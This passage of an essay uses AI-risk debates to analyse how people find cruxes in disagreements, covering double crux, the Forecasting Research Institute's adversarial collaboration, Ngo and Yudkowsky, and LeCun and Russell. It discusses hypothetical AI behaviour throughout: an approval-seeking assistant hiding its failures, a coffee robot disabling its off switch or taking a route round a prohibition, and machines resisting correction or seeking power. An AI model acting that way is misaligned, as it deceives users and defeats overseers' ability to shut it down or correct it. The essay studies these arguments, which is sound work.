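Now suppose that Ben doubts both premises. He still expects the training to produce an assistant that doesn't seek approval, and he also thinks an approval-seeking assistant would report its failures, because users stop approving once they discover hidden ones. Ben puts *g* and *c* at 0.1, Ana puts them at 0.9, and they agree on 0.1 for *b*. Ana's total is 0.82 and Ben's is 0.10.

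| Premise swap | Ana, starting at 0.82 | Ben, starting at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the other's general claim | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Adopts the other's classification | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Each premise is a crux for Ana, since giving up either one lowers her probability for the conclusion from 0.82 to 0.18 or below. Neither is a crux for Ben, because accepting one premise would still leave him rejecting the other. If Ana persuades him that approval-seekers hide their failures, he will answer that this assistant won't be an approval-seeker. If she persuades him that it will be, he will answer that it will report its failures anyway.

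The difference arises because the conclusion needs both premises, so Ana relies on both, while either of Ben's doubts is enough for him. Two people can therefore be honest, clear and willing to change their minds, and still find no double crux among the premises. Joining the premises into one statement, "the training will produce an approval-seeker, and approval-seekers hide their mistakes", does give a double crux, but that statement nearly restates the conclusion.

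Of the 0.72 gap, 0.64 closes only if Ben changes his mind about both premises. Averaging over the two orders hides this. It assigns 0.40 to the general claim and 0.32 to the classification, which suggests that changing his mind about either one would close about half the gap. So it is worth doing the swaps from both people's starting points before averaging.

Ana can easily mistake Ben's position for stubbornness, because he concedes a point when she refutes his objection but doesn't change his forecast. Suppose she convinces him of the classification, raising his *c* from 0.1 to 0.9. His total is still only 0.10, and both of them may feel that the conversation was a waste of time. But the general claim has now become a crux for him, because raising his *g* to 0.9 as well would bring his total to 0.82. Anyone who judges the conversation only by whether Ben's conclusion has moved will stop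 before discussing that claim.

Doubters don't always have this advantage. If Ana had a second, independent reason to expect hidden mistakes, Ben would have to answer both. Arguments that AI is dangerous often need several premises to all be true, which favours the doubter in any one argument. But someone who finds several such arguments convincing may not depend on any one of them.

Two sides can also each have cruxes that the other doesn't share. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 11 people worried about an AI catastrophe and 11 sceptics looked for questions whose answers would change their forecasts. The worried group's highest-ranked questions tended to be about alignment and research on it, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful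 ways. Much of what would have reassured the worried group would have done little to change the sceptics' forecasts.

### How likely a crux is to change anyone's mind

By the plain definition, "the company exists" is a crux for Ana, because she would stop expecting hidden mistakes from its assistant if the company didn't exist. But it isn't worth debating, because a useful crux must also be in some doubt.

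Dai and colleagues combine the two by measuring a question's value of information, which is how much its answer would reduce someone's uncertainty on average. They measure it in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In the first example, learning for certain whether the assistant seeks approval would be worth about 0.36 bits to Ana but only 0.16 to Ben, because he is already fairly sure of the answer. In the second example, it would be worth 0.21 bits to Ana and nothing to Ben, who expects a 10% chance of failure either way.

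A question can be valuable to both people without bringing their forecasts closer together. Each person's present forecast is the average of the forecasts they would make after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. So if two people give the answers the same chances, they should expect their disagreement to be, on average, at least as large afterwards as it is now. They can expect a question to narrow the gap only if they give the answers different chances, which is why B has to be something they disagree about.

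The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that when people disagree a lot, no single question is likely to reduce the disagreement much, because if such a question existed they would already disagree less. That seems right when people expect the same answer to a question, but in the first example Ana and Ben expect different ones. Ana gives the classification 80% and Ben gives it 10%, and settling it would shrink their disagreement about the conclusion from 57 percentage points to ten at most. The suggestion is therefore a reason to look for questions that the two sides would answer differently.

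### Limits of the numbers

Nobody has a record of a thousand similar training runs from which to calculate *c*. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a single probability is often a poor way to express this kind of uncertainty, because it hides how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. If someone has seen only three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank, then between one and four of its six faces have a star. Asked for a single probability of rolling a star, that person might reasonably say one in three. In the same way, a 25% forecast of catastrophe might come from someone with solid evidence on both sides or from someone with almost no evidence.

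Lohn's remedy is to judge the strength of the evidence for an outcome separately from the strength of the evidence against it. This works well for premises. If Ben's 10% for the classification is based on experiments with similar assistants, Ana should ask to see them. If it is a hunch, they might do better to run the experiment than to argue about the number.

Refusing to use numbers has a drawback too, because it can hide disagreements that even rough numbers would reveal. Sabien retells a story about analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency in the 1950s who had all agreed to write that something was a "serious possibility". When their colleague Sherman Kent asked what they meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

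A sensible compromise is to vary the numbers and see whether the ranking of the premises stays the same. In the first example, suppose Ben's *c* is really 0.3 and his *g* is 0.6. The classification then accounts for about 0.33 of the gap and the general claim for 0.17. The classification still matters more, but by a factor of two instead of nearly twelve. If small changes reversed the order, we couldn't tell from the numbers which premise matters more.

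The premises may also depend on each other. The formula still works if *g* is the chance that this assistant fails given that it is a K system, but people often use a different number, such as the failure rate of the most extreme K systems they can think of. Suppose Ana gives a 20% chance that the assistant will seek approval strongly and a 60% chance that it will do so only mildly. She thinks a strong approval-seeker has a 90% chance of hiding its mistakes and a mild one a 30% chance. If she sets *c* at 0.8, which covers both kinds, but *g* at 0.9, which applies only to the strong kind, she gets her old total of 0.74. The correct *g* for the mixture is 0.45, which gives a total of 0.38. Her answer nearly doubles because the middle term means any approval-seeker in one premise and only a strong one in the other.

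Premise swaps can mislead for a similar reason, because they change one number and hold the others fixed. If Ben learned that the assistant sought approval even though the company had tried hard to prevent it, he might also lose confidence in the company's other precautions and raise his *g*. Lists of cruxes have the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that its questions were probably related, so adding up the separate effects of several answers would not give their combined effect.

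The most serious difficulty for double crux is that beliefs often rest on many small reasons. CFAR mentions a person with about eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough. That person could lose any three without changing their mind, so none of the eight is a crux. Or suppose someone starts with even odds on a statement and finds ten independent pieces of evidence, each doubling the odds in its favour. The odds are then 1,024 to 1. Refuting any one piece lowers them to 512 to 1, which leaves the person more than 99.8% sure.

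Such a person may be reasoning well and still answer "no" every time a facilitator asks whether something is a crux. Pressing them for a single crux could lead them to name one reason and give it more weight than it deserves. It works better to ask each person which reasons move them most, and to discuss those in order until the next one no longer seems worth the time. They don't need to share a crux for this, and they can stop talking and read something whenever they would learn more that way.

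People may not know which of their reasons matter, and a language model asked to find the crux of a decision may not be able to identify its own cruxes. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast the same events many times. They counted a factual question as a crux if the forecasts took different sides on it and the answer could have changed the conclusion. They also asked models to predict these cruxes in advance. In both of the cases they show in detail, a basketball game and a possible airline bankruptcy, the predicted cruxes matched the actual ones less often than a random reshuffling of the two lists would have. Reading a single finished forecast worked better but still missed many of the cruxes, and the researchers had to compare many forecasts to find the rest.

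## Evidence on whether these methods work

The best evidence for argument mapping comes from classrooms. In *Improving Analytical Reasoning and Argument Understanding* (2018), Simon Cullen and colleagues compared Princeton students who took a 12-week seminar on mapping with students who didn't. The seminar students mapped extracts from philosophy papers and got individual feedback every week. On logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, they improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than the comparison students (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). If the two groups had started level, a gap of that size would put the average seminar student ahead of about three-quarters of the comparison group. Graders who didn't know who wrote each essay also preferred the seminar students' essays, by 0.87 standard deviations, with a wider interval of 0.26 to 1.48.

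These students were not randomly assigned, and the seminar gave them close attention as well as maps, so the maps may explain only part of the gain. Earlier results have the same weakness. *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning* (van Gelder and colleagues, 2004) reported a gain of about 0.8 standard deviations on a critical thinking test after one semester of mapping. A 2007 meta-analysis by Claudia Álvarez found an average gain of 0.78 standard deviations for courses with a lot of mapping practice, but it relied heavily on scores from before and after a course, and some students would have improved anyway.

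In these tests, students look for the flaw or missing assumption in a short passage, a skill that anyone looking for a crux needs. But each question has a right answer, and students don't have to work out whether someone they disagree with means something different by a key word. The studies measured reasoning and writing, not whether two people who disagreed found the disputed premise any sooner.

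*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on conversations about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the premises of "doomers" and "boomers" into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones to find where the two sides disagree. An analysis like this can show where stated arguments diverge, but only the speakers can say whether giving up a premise would change their minds.

### Double crux

The evidence for double crux is testimony. CFAR surveyed people before a workshop and again about a year later, but the survey covered the workshop as a whole and had no control group. Defenders of the technique have pointed to the comments under CFAR's original post and to CFAR's roughly 1,000 alumni. One critic replied that plenty of intelligent people also vouch for homeopathy. Members of a Chicago discussion group who tried the technique in pairs at blackboards reported only moderate success, and said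 that most of the conversations lost focus after the first 15 minutes.

A commenter on the original post suggested that looking for a crux might contribute little, and that the conversations might go better simply because the exercise gives people something to do other than win. We can't tell from participants' reports, since the people who report good conversations had both the cooperative mood and the crux. An experiment could separate the two effects by having half of the pairs look for a double crux and the other half only try to understand each other. Judges who didn't know which pairs were which would then assess how well each pair had located its disagreement.

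The critic who brought up homeopathy also thought double crux was rarely needed. Some disagreements can be settled by looking up the answer, and others depend on values or standards of evidence, which no fact will settle. Double crux would help only with factual questions where the evidence is ambiguous, which the critic seldom came across. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 looks like such a question, and one group of researchers spent two months looking for its cruxes.

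### Two months of looking for cruxes about AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity for 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never seriously considered the arguments for worry.

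The follow-up project in April and May 2023, with 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics, partly tested that suspicion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts, and all had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

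Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side. The pair summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each question, and about an hour on each of four questions. For every question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if the event happened. A catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

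The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI, a response that had picked up after the release of GPT-4 that spring. So even this small convergence was partly due to the news.

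Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did, although some participants still felt misunderstood. Such projects also often end without either side converting the other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents in this way. About 34% said someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated.

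### What the best cruxes were worth

Rosenberg and colleagues gave each question two scores. The first, value of information, is how much a person can expect to gain from learning the answer, as a percentage of what they would gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens. The second, value of discrimination, is how much closer two people can expect their views to be once they know the answer. It is negative if they can expect their views to be further apart.

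The table gives median forecasts for five of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row do not necessarily average to the group's overall forecast.

| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance of event | Worried: catastrophe if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: catastrophe if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
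| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other, for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

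Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic wouldn't change their view at all if the alignment researchers became less worried. Participants presumably thought that whatever convinced their peers would convince them too, rather than planning to copy them. These questions are poor cruxes in CFAR's sense because they don't identify the fact that would change people's minds. The question about economic growth, which people often bring up in arguments about AI, was uninformative for the median member of either group.

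The first question in the table did the most to bring the two sides together. The testers in that question would be METR, an organisation that checks AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group. One of the question's two versions was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant. No other question was the best crux for more than seven pairs.

Even so, learning the answer would narrow the disagreement only slightly on average. In the middle-ranked pair, Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9% (both names are aliases). If the testers found the dangerous abilities, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 30. If they didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4%, Blake would hardly move, and the gap would shrink to about 19. Blake thought the finding 15% likely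 and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into a 22% chance. Weighting the two gaps by that chance gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than before. That is a reduction of about 4.6%, though Rosenberg and colleagues, using a logarithmic measure, put it at 5.35%.

A premise swap shows why the effect is so small. If Yael adopted Blake's 15% for the finding and kept everything else, Yael's forecast for the catastrophe would fall only from 22.9% to 21.1%. If Yael instead adopted Blake's view of what would follow from each answer, the forecast would fall to 0.2%. Unlike Ana and Ben, Blake and Yael disagree about the if-then statements. Their best question therefore isn't a double crux, because no answer to it would bring Blake close to Yael's conclusion.

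Some of this follows from arithmetic. A present forecast is an average of possible later ones, so someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that it will ever rise to 1%. A sceptic that confident will therefore find almost every question uninformative.

The answers to some questions could even widen the disagreement. If the alignment researchers did halve their estimates, the worried group's estimate would fall to 6% and much of the disagreement would disappear. But both groups think this unlikely, and if it doesn't happen, the worried group's estimate will rise to about 32% while the sceptics' stays the same.

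Whether a sceptic's move from 0.1% to 1% counts as a change of mind depends on the conclusion in dispute. As a forecast, 1% is still far from 25%. But one sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying. If the dispute is over whether governments should treat the risk as urgent, these two may never have disagreed with the worried group, and someone looking for cruxes about the forecast would miss that.

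### Where the disagreement was instead

The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. Both groups would therefore accept the claim "we will build very powerful AI" on an argument map. But when the researchers asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

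Part of that gap may come from how people interpreted "powerful". Some sceptics thought an AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require humans. "Displace" is also unclear, and one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether it would include people deferring to AI advisers that really represented their interests. Running Chalmers's test on both words before comparing the dates would have been worthwhile.

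The sides were closer on a broader question, which covered the next thousand years and counted a halving of the population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing and about which disasters count. But the sides remained far apart on disasters this century that some people would survive. The median probability of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32% for the worried group and 1% for the sceptics.

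Participants also drew opposite conclusions from the same principle, that a long chain of specific events is unlikely. The sceptics listed everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, multiplied the chances and got a small number. The worried participants did the same with everything that would have to go right for humanity to survive. Each side saw itself as the doubter, who is right if any one link in the chain fails. No single event before 2030 would settle which list to start from.

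This stemmed from a difference in how the two groups weighed evidence. The worried group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics trusted the record of how slowly the world usually changes and wanted to see AI systems doing dangerous things. Double crux's critic had called this kind of disagreement too hard for the method.

### How far to trust the scores

All of these scores depend on people predicting how they would react to news, and some evidence suggests they do this badly. Participants predicted what chance of catastrophe they would give if AI killed people in two separate incidents by 2030, with more deaths in the second. After ten minutes' thought, the median answer among worried participants was 37%. After an hour, on a longer version of the question, it was 17%, which was below the group's starting forecast. Individual answers to the longer version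 ranged from 6% to 90%. Worried participants also tended to expect that new AI policies wouldn't change their forecasts much, but several later lowered their forecasts because of new attention from policymakers.

With 22 people, chance could account for much of the ranking of questions. The study also had no comparison group that talked for two months without looking for cruxes, so it can't show whether the search helped. It is still useful to know that well-informed people searched hard for a fact they could check by 2030 that would settle their disagreement and didn't find one.

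Asking people for their cruxes may produce more informative questions than picking popular ones, though it takes a lot of work. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds, and wrote 75 questions from the answers. Eight forecasters, who tended to be sceptical, then rated a selection of these against the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). But the best question in the whole selection, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and governments responding ineffectually, had only 6.3% of the value of knowing the final outcome, so most of the uncertainty would remain.

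Forecasting records so far don't show which side to trust on long-term AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions from the 2022 tournament that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more badly. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025. But across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views of the long-term risks. Most of the questions from the 2023 project won't resolve until 2030.

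### Ngo and Yudkowsky

Two people can also just argue at length. In September 2021, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in an online chat how hard it would be to make advanced AI do what its makers intend. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares moderated. They wrote summaries along the way but had no agreed list of cruxes and no scoring. They published the transcripts that November, beginning with *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*.

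Yudkowsky's argument fits the two-premise form. The general claim is that a system that can search widely for plans to achieve difficult outcomes is dangerous by default. The classification is that any AI capable enough to stop everyone else from building a catastrophic AI will be such a system. His example of a way to stop them was to use nanotechnology to melt the world's specialised computer chips.

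Ngo granted much of the general claim, at least for extremely capable systems, but mainly doubted the classification. He thought an AI might do valuable scientific work, including research on AI safety, before it became a dangerous planner, or it might only propose plans and leave people to carry them out. Yudkowsky conceded that something as narrow as a theorem prover could be safe, but thought it would be too weak to prevent the catastrophe. He also thought that most of the danger from a system that only proposes plans came from the search that produces the plan, whoever carries it out.

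That is progress by the standard of an argument map, because it leaves a fairly specific question about how much useful work an AI can do before it has to plan in the dangerous way. But they didn't settle on a test for it. In the next instalment, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains*, they couldn't agree on how far to trust the theory behind Yudkowsky's confidence. Ngo asked what it had predicted in advance. Yudkowsky compared it to the laws of thermodynamics, which let a physicist reject a perpetual motion machine without studying the design, and suggested that people come to see how strong such theories are by working through problems. Ngo still thought Yudkowsky was far too confident.

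The two formats are hard to compare, since one had 22 people forecast the chance of a catastrophe and the other had two specialists discuss a technical problem. Ngo and Yudkowsky came closer to isolating a particular premise, while the forecasters learned how little the answers to their best questions would change their forecasts. In both, participants disagreed about how much a theoretical argument can establish before anyone has built the system it describes.

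## LeCun and Russell on whether a robot would protect its off switch

In September 2019, several well-known AI researchers argued on Facebook about whether an intelligent machine would try to stop people from switching it off. Yann LeCun of Facebook had posted "Don't Fear the Terminator", a *Scientific American* article he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They thought people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, intelligence does not produce that drive any more than horns do. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread.

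An early commenter objected that, because of instrumental convergence, a machine could seek power without any such drive. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put the argument in mathematical form, using a robot that fetches coffee. It has two premises:

- General claim: machines that pursue a fixed objective will resist shutdown, because they can't achieve the objective once they are off.
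- Classification: future AI systems will be machines that pursue a fixed objective.
- Conclusion: future AI systems will resist shutdown.

### The coffee robot with numbers

Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a model in which an agent chooses between actions whose possible results and rewards are all specified. The robot gets a reward only for fetching the coffee. There is some probability, "however small", that a person will switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said the best plan for fetching the coffee necessarily includes pressing the button.

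Let the coffee be worth 1, let *p* be the chance that someone switches the robot off before it delivers, and let *c* be the reward the robot loses by preventing this. Its expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − *c* if it prevents the shutdown, since it is then sure to deliver the coffee. Preventing the shutdown is therefore better only if *p* is greater than *c*. Russell's "however small" is right because the robot loses no reward by pressing his button, so *c* is 0.

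Now suppose the designers add a penalty, *d*, for preventing a shutdown. The robot then gets 1 − *c* − *d* if it prevents one, so prevention is better only if *p* is greater than *c* + *d*.

| *p* | *c* | *d* | Leaves the switch alone | Prevents shutdown | Better for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | Prevent |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.95 | Leave alone |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Prevent |
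| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.85 | Leave alone |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.85 | Prevent |

The penalty changes the answer in the fourth row but is too small to do so in the fifth, where shutdown is much more likely. A penalty of 1 would be enough in every row, since the robot can lose at most one coffee.

But if a shutdown would stop the robot from fetching 1,000 future coffees, even a 1% chance of shutdown means an expected loss of 10 coffees, and a penalty of 1 no longer deters it. The more a machine can still achieve, the larger the penalty has to be. Designers could avoid this by forbidding the action outright, which amounts to an unlimited penalty.

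A prohibition works only on the actions it covers. Suppose the designers forbid the button, but the robot can also take the back stairs, where nobody can reach its switch, and loses 0.02 by doing so. If *p* is 0.10, the back stairs give it 0.98 and the normal route gives it 0.90, so it takes the back stairs, however large the penalty on the button. The designers could instead forbid "anything that prevents a shutdown", but then the robot has to judge which actions that covers, including whether it may take the back stairs on a day when it would do so only because they are quicker.

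### Where each remark belongs

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, did most to keep the discussion going. Two other AI researchers, Francesca Rossi and Richard Mallah, also joined in. Most of the remarks fit on one argument map:

- Conclusion: future AI systems will resist shutdown.
  - General claim: machines that pursue a fixed objective will resist shutdown.
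    - For: the coffee robot does, with no built-in survival instinct (Russell).
    - Against: people would retaliate, so killing them is a bad plan (Zador).
    - Against: the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee (LeCun).
    - Against: subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in objectives do (LeCun).
  - Classification: future AI systems will pursue a fixed objective.
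    - Against: nobody would be stupid enough to leave out safeguards (LeCun, Rossi).
      - Against that: Facebook gave a very powerful system the wrong objective (Russell).
      - Against that: there are too many caveats to write down, and companies want to make money before their systems are safe (Mallah).
      - Against that: a single foolish or greedy person might do it (Bengio).
    - Against: people can change the objective when problems appear (LeCun).
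    - Against: today's systems stop pursuing their objective once training ends (LeCun).

Zador's objection raises *c*. If pressing the button carries a 20% chance that people will destroy the robot before it delivers, pressing is worthwhile only when the chance of shutdown is above 20%. Russell answered, with some sarcasm, that the button is the best choice in the case as he defined it, which is true but doesn't establish what *c* would be outside the toy case. But Zador also said that an all-powerful robot would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting a force field around its switch. Russell replied that this is one of the things safety researchers want to avoid. So Zador's objection is good against the claim that the robot would kill people, but much weaker against the claim that it would resist shutdown.

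LeCun's point about the delivered coffee means the robot has a limited amount to lose, so a modest penalty is more likely to work. His point doesn't help before the delivery, or with a machine whose task never ends.

LeCun's evidence that subgoals are weak is that orangutans, which are not social animals, don't try to dominate others. This fits Russell's calculation just as well, because an orangutan that would gain little by ruling others has no reason to try, whether subgoals are weak or strong.

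Two of LeCun's other points belong on a different map, one whose conclusion is that AI will cause a catastrophe. He said that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to neutralise it would win every time, given similar computing resources. Both are reasons to think that a machine which resisted shutdown would lose. The article's original point about the drive to dominate is an objection to a reason that Russell never gave.

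### What LeCun accepted

LeCun wrote that he understood instrumental convergence but thought it would matter only in "a fantasy world" where people could design superintelligent machines but gave them moronic objectives with no safeguards. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people. On this reading, LeCun accepts the result for the toy robot and denies that anyone would build such a machine. Russell answered that there is "no hope" of working out the right objective in advance and putting it into the machine.

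I think this reading is mostly right, but it makes LeCun's position tidier than it was. He also used the orangutan example to attack the general claim. And he expected his other measures to prevent a catastrophe in the unlikely event that the safeguards failed. So convincing him that the safeguards would be inadequate might have changed his mind about whether machines would resist shutdown without making him expect a disaster.

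Part of the dispute is about the word "fixed". Russell's "standard model" of AI covers any system that optimises a fixed, known objective. An objective that rewards coffee and penalises interference with the switch is still fixed in that sense. LeCun was usually talking about an objective with no safeguards in it, or one that nobody could change later. Numbering the first two senses separates the premises:

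| Sense | General claim | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed₁: the objective stays the same while the machine pursues it | Depends on how good the safeguards in the objective are | Plausible for a machine that plans its own actions |
| Fixed₂: it also contains no safeguards | Strong, if resisting is cheap | LeCun thinks nobody would build it |

Russell's argument in the first row is good only if the safeguards are likely to have gaps. LeCun's objection in the second row is good, but it doesn't show that a machine with safeguards would be safe. The quality of the safeguards can fall under the general claim or the classification, depending on how someone defines the kind of machine, which is the redrawing problem again.

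The essay *Fetch The Coffee!*, written soon afterwards, finds another ambiguity, in what kind of robot is meant. The toy robot is a simple machine for which "switch off the human" is just one more available action. The robot that people worry about is a general servant that can also cure diseases and work out for itself what "fetch the coffee" means. It has to realise that a photograph of coffee won't do and that a route through Timbuktu would take too long. The essay suggests, on LeCun's behalf, that a servant that understands this much might also understand that it shouldn't kill anyone on the way, so designers wouldn't have to add every safeguard themselves. A commenter replied that the servant's real objective would be something like satisfying requests, so it could understand coffee perfectly and still breed creatures whose requests are easy to satisfy. The reply seems right to me as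 far as it goes, because a machine can know what people meant without having an objective that makes it act on that knowledge. But the reply also assumes that the designers failed to write a better objective, which LeCun disputes.

### What one example showed each side

LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He saw this as an ordinary correction, like adding seat belts to cars. Russell said it proved his point, since Facebook had given a system that reaches billions of people the wrong objective and then had to replace it. They agreed about what Facebook had done, but LeCun gave more weight to the correction and Russell to the original mistake.

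A better candidate for the crux is whether people will find and fix the flaws in a machine's objective before the machine can do irreparable harm. LeCun came close to saying this near the end of the thread. He suggested that everyone agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of an objective, that people must therefore be able to update it, and that they must do so when bad effects emerge. He suggested that they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective nobody could modify.

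The coffee calculation also applies to updates. If engineers plan to give the robot an objective about tea instead, it will fetch less coffee after the change, so its present objective gives it a reason to stop them. LeCun expected machines' objectives to be easier to correct than people's because engineers can modify a machine's firmware, but they can do this only if the machine lets them. The ability to make corrections is therefore a poor reply to the worry about shutdown unless some safeguard already stops the machine from resisting correction.

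### Bengio's summary and Turner's review

Bengio paused the debate to summarise it. LeCun and Zador say it would be stupid to build machines with a drive to dominate. Russell says dangerous behaviour can arise without one, from an imperfect objective and the subgoals it creates. LeCun and Zador reply that people would add laws to protect humans. Russell worries that these laws will always have a gap, and that a powerful machine could exploit it as corporations exploit gaps in the law. LeCun and Zador propose defensive robots, but these might also have flawed objectives, and they would carry weapons.

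Bengio concluded that the disagreement depends on whether people can handle the misalignment between a machine's objective and human values. He thought success was a reasonable hope but far from certain. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell might not accept the remaining risk.

If that were right, the two sides could agree on the forecast and still disagree about what to do. A 0.1% chance of killing everyone amounts to about eight million expected deaths, which many people would consider worth a great deal of effort to prevent. But nobody else in the thread gave a number. Russell said there is "no hope" of writing down the right objective, so he would probably have put the chance of failure far higher if AI researchers kept to the standard model. He proposed instead building machines that are uncertain about what people want and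 avoid disturbing things whose value is unclear.

Alex Turner, who was then trying to prove theorems about instrumental convergence, later called the debate "really, really confused". He wrote that the participants should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, given the environment and one's beliefs about the objective the machine might have. He added that one could instead ask how likely a machine is to learn to seek power, since training may not produce the best strategy.

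Turner's question removes much of the confusion. Russell had shown that resisting shutdown is best for one objective in one environment. LeCun and Zador had pointed out that people choose the objective. Turner considered this a good point, but it doesn't tell us how often people will choose well. If designers have, say, a 90% chance of writing safeguards without gaps, and resisting is the best strategy in 80% of the cases where they fail, then the chance that resisting is best is 8%. Someone who lowers the 90% to 20% gets 64%. Two people with these estimates would know that they disagree about how likely designers are to succeed, although neither would have an easy way to measure it.

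### LeCun's design

In 2019 LeCun complained that the debate would be about "the sex of angels" until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine. In 2022 he published such a design in "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence".

The machine in the paper has a perception module that estimates the current state of the world, a world model that predicts what would follow from a sequence of actions, and a cost module that scores the prediction. It plans by searching for the sequence with the lowest cost. The cost module consists of a hard-wired Intrinsic Cost, which measures immediate "discomfort" such as a low battery or contact with extreme heat, and a critic, which learns to predict future Intrinsic Cost. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes, compares changes in the critic to the influence of culture, norms and other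 people.

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, divides the costs differently, into a task objective and guardrails. To travel from New York University to Paris, the machine would first plan at a high level to reduce its distance from Paris. The next level down would then have the subgoal of reaching the airport, and a lower level would have the subgoal of going down to the street to find a taxi. Guardrails, which LeCun calls "immutable", apply at every level. In principle, then, a machine looking for a taxi would reject any plan whose predicted result breaks a guardrail, even if that plan would get it to Paris sooner.

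LeCun's machine would have a fixed objective in the first sense of "fixed". It would choose its actions by searching for whatever best satisfies an objective whose core never changes. According to the paper, neither learning nor outside modification should be able to change the Intrinsic Cost, so that the machine doesn't drift towards bad behaviour. This fits awkwardly with LeCun's view in 2019 that objectives must be easy to update. The trainable critic gives people some influence, and engineers could presumably install a new Intrinsic Cost in the next version, but a mistake in the hard-wired part would remain in the version already running.

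### Byrnes's reply

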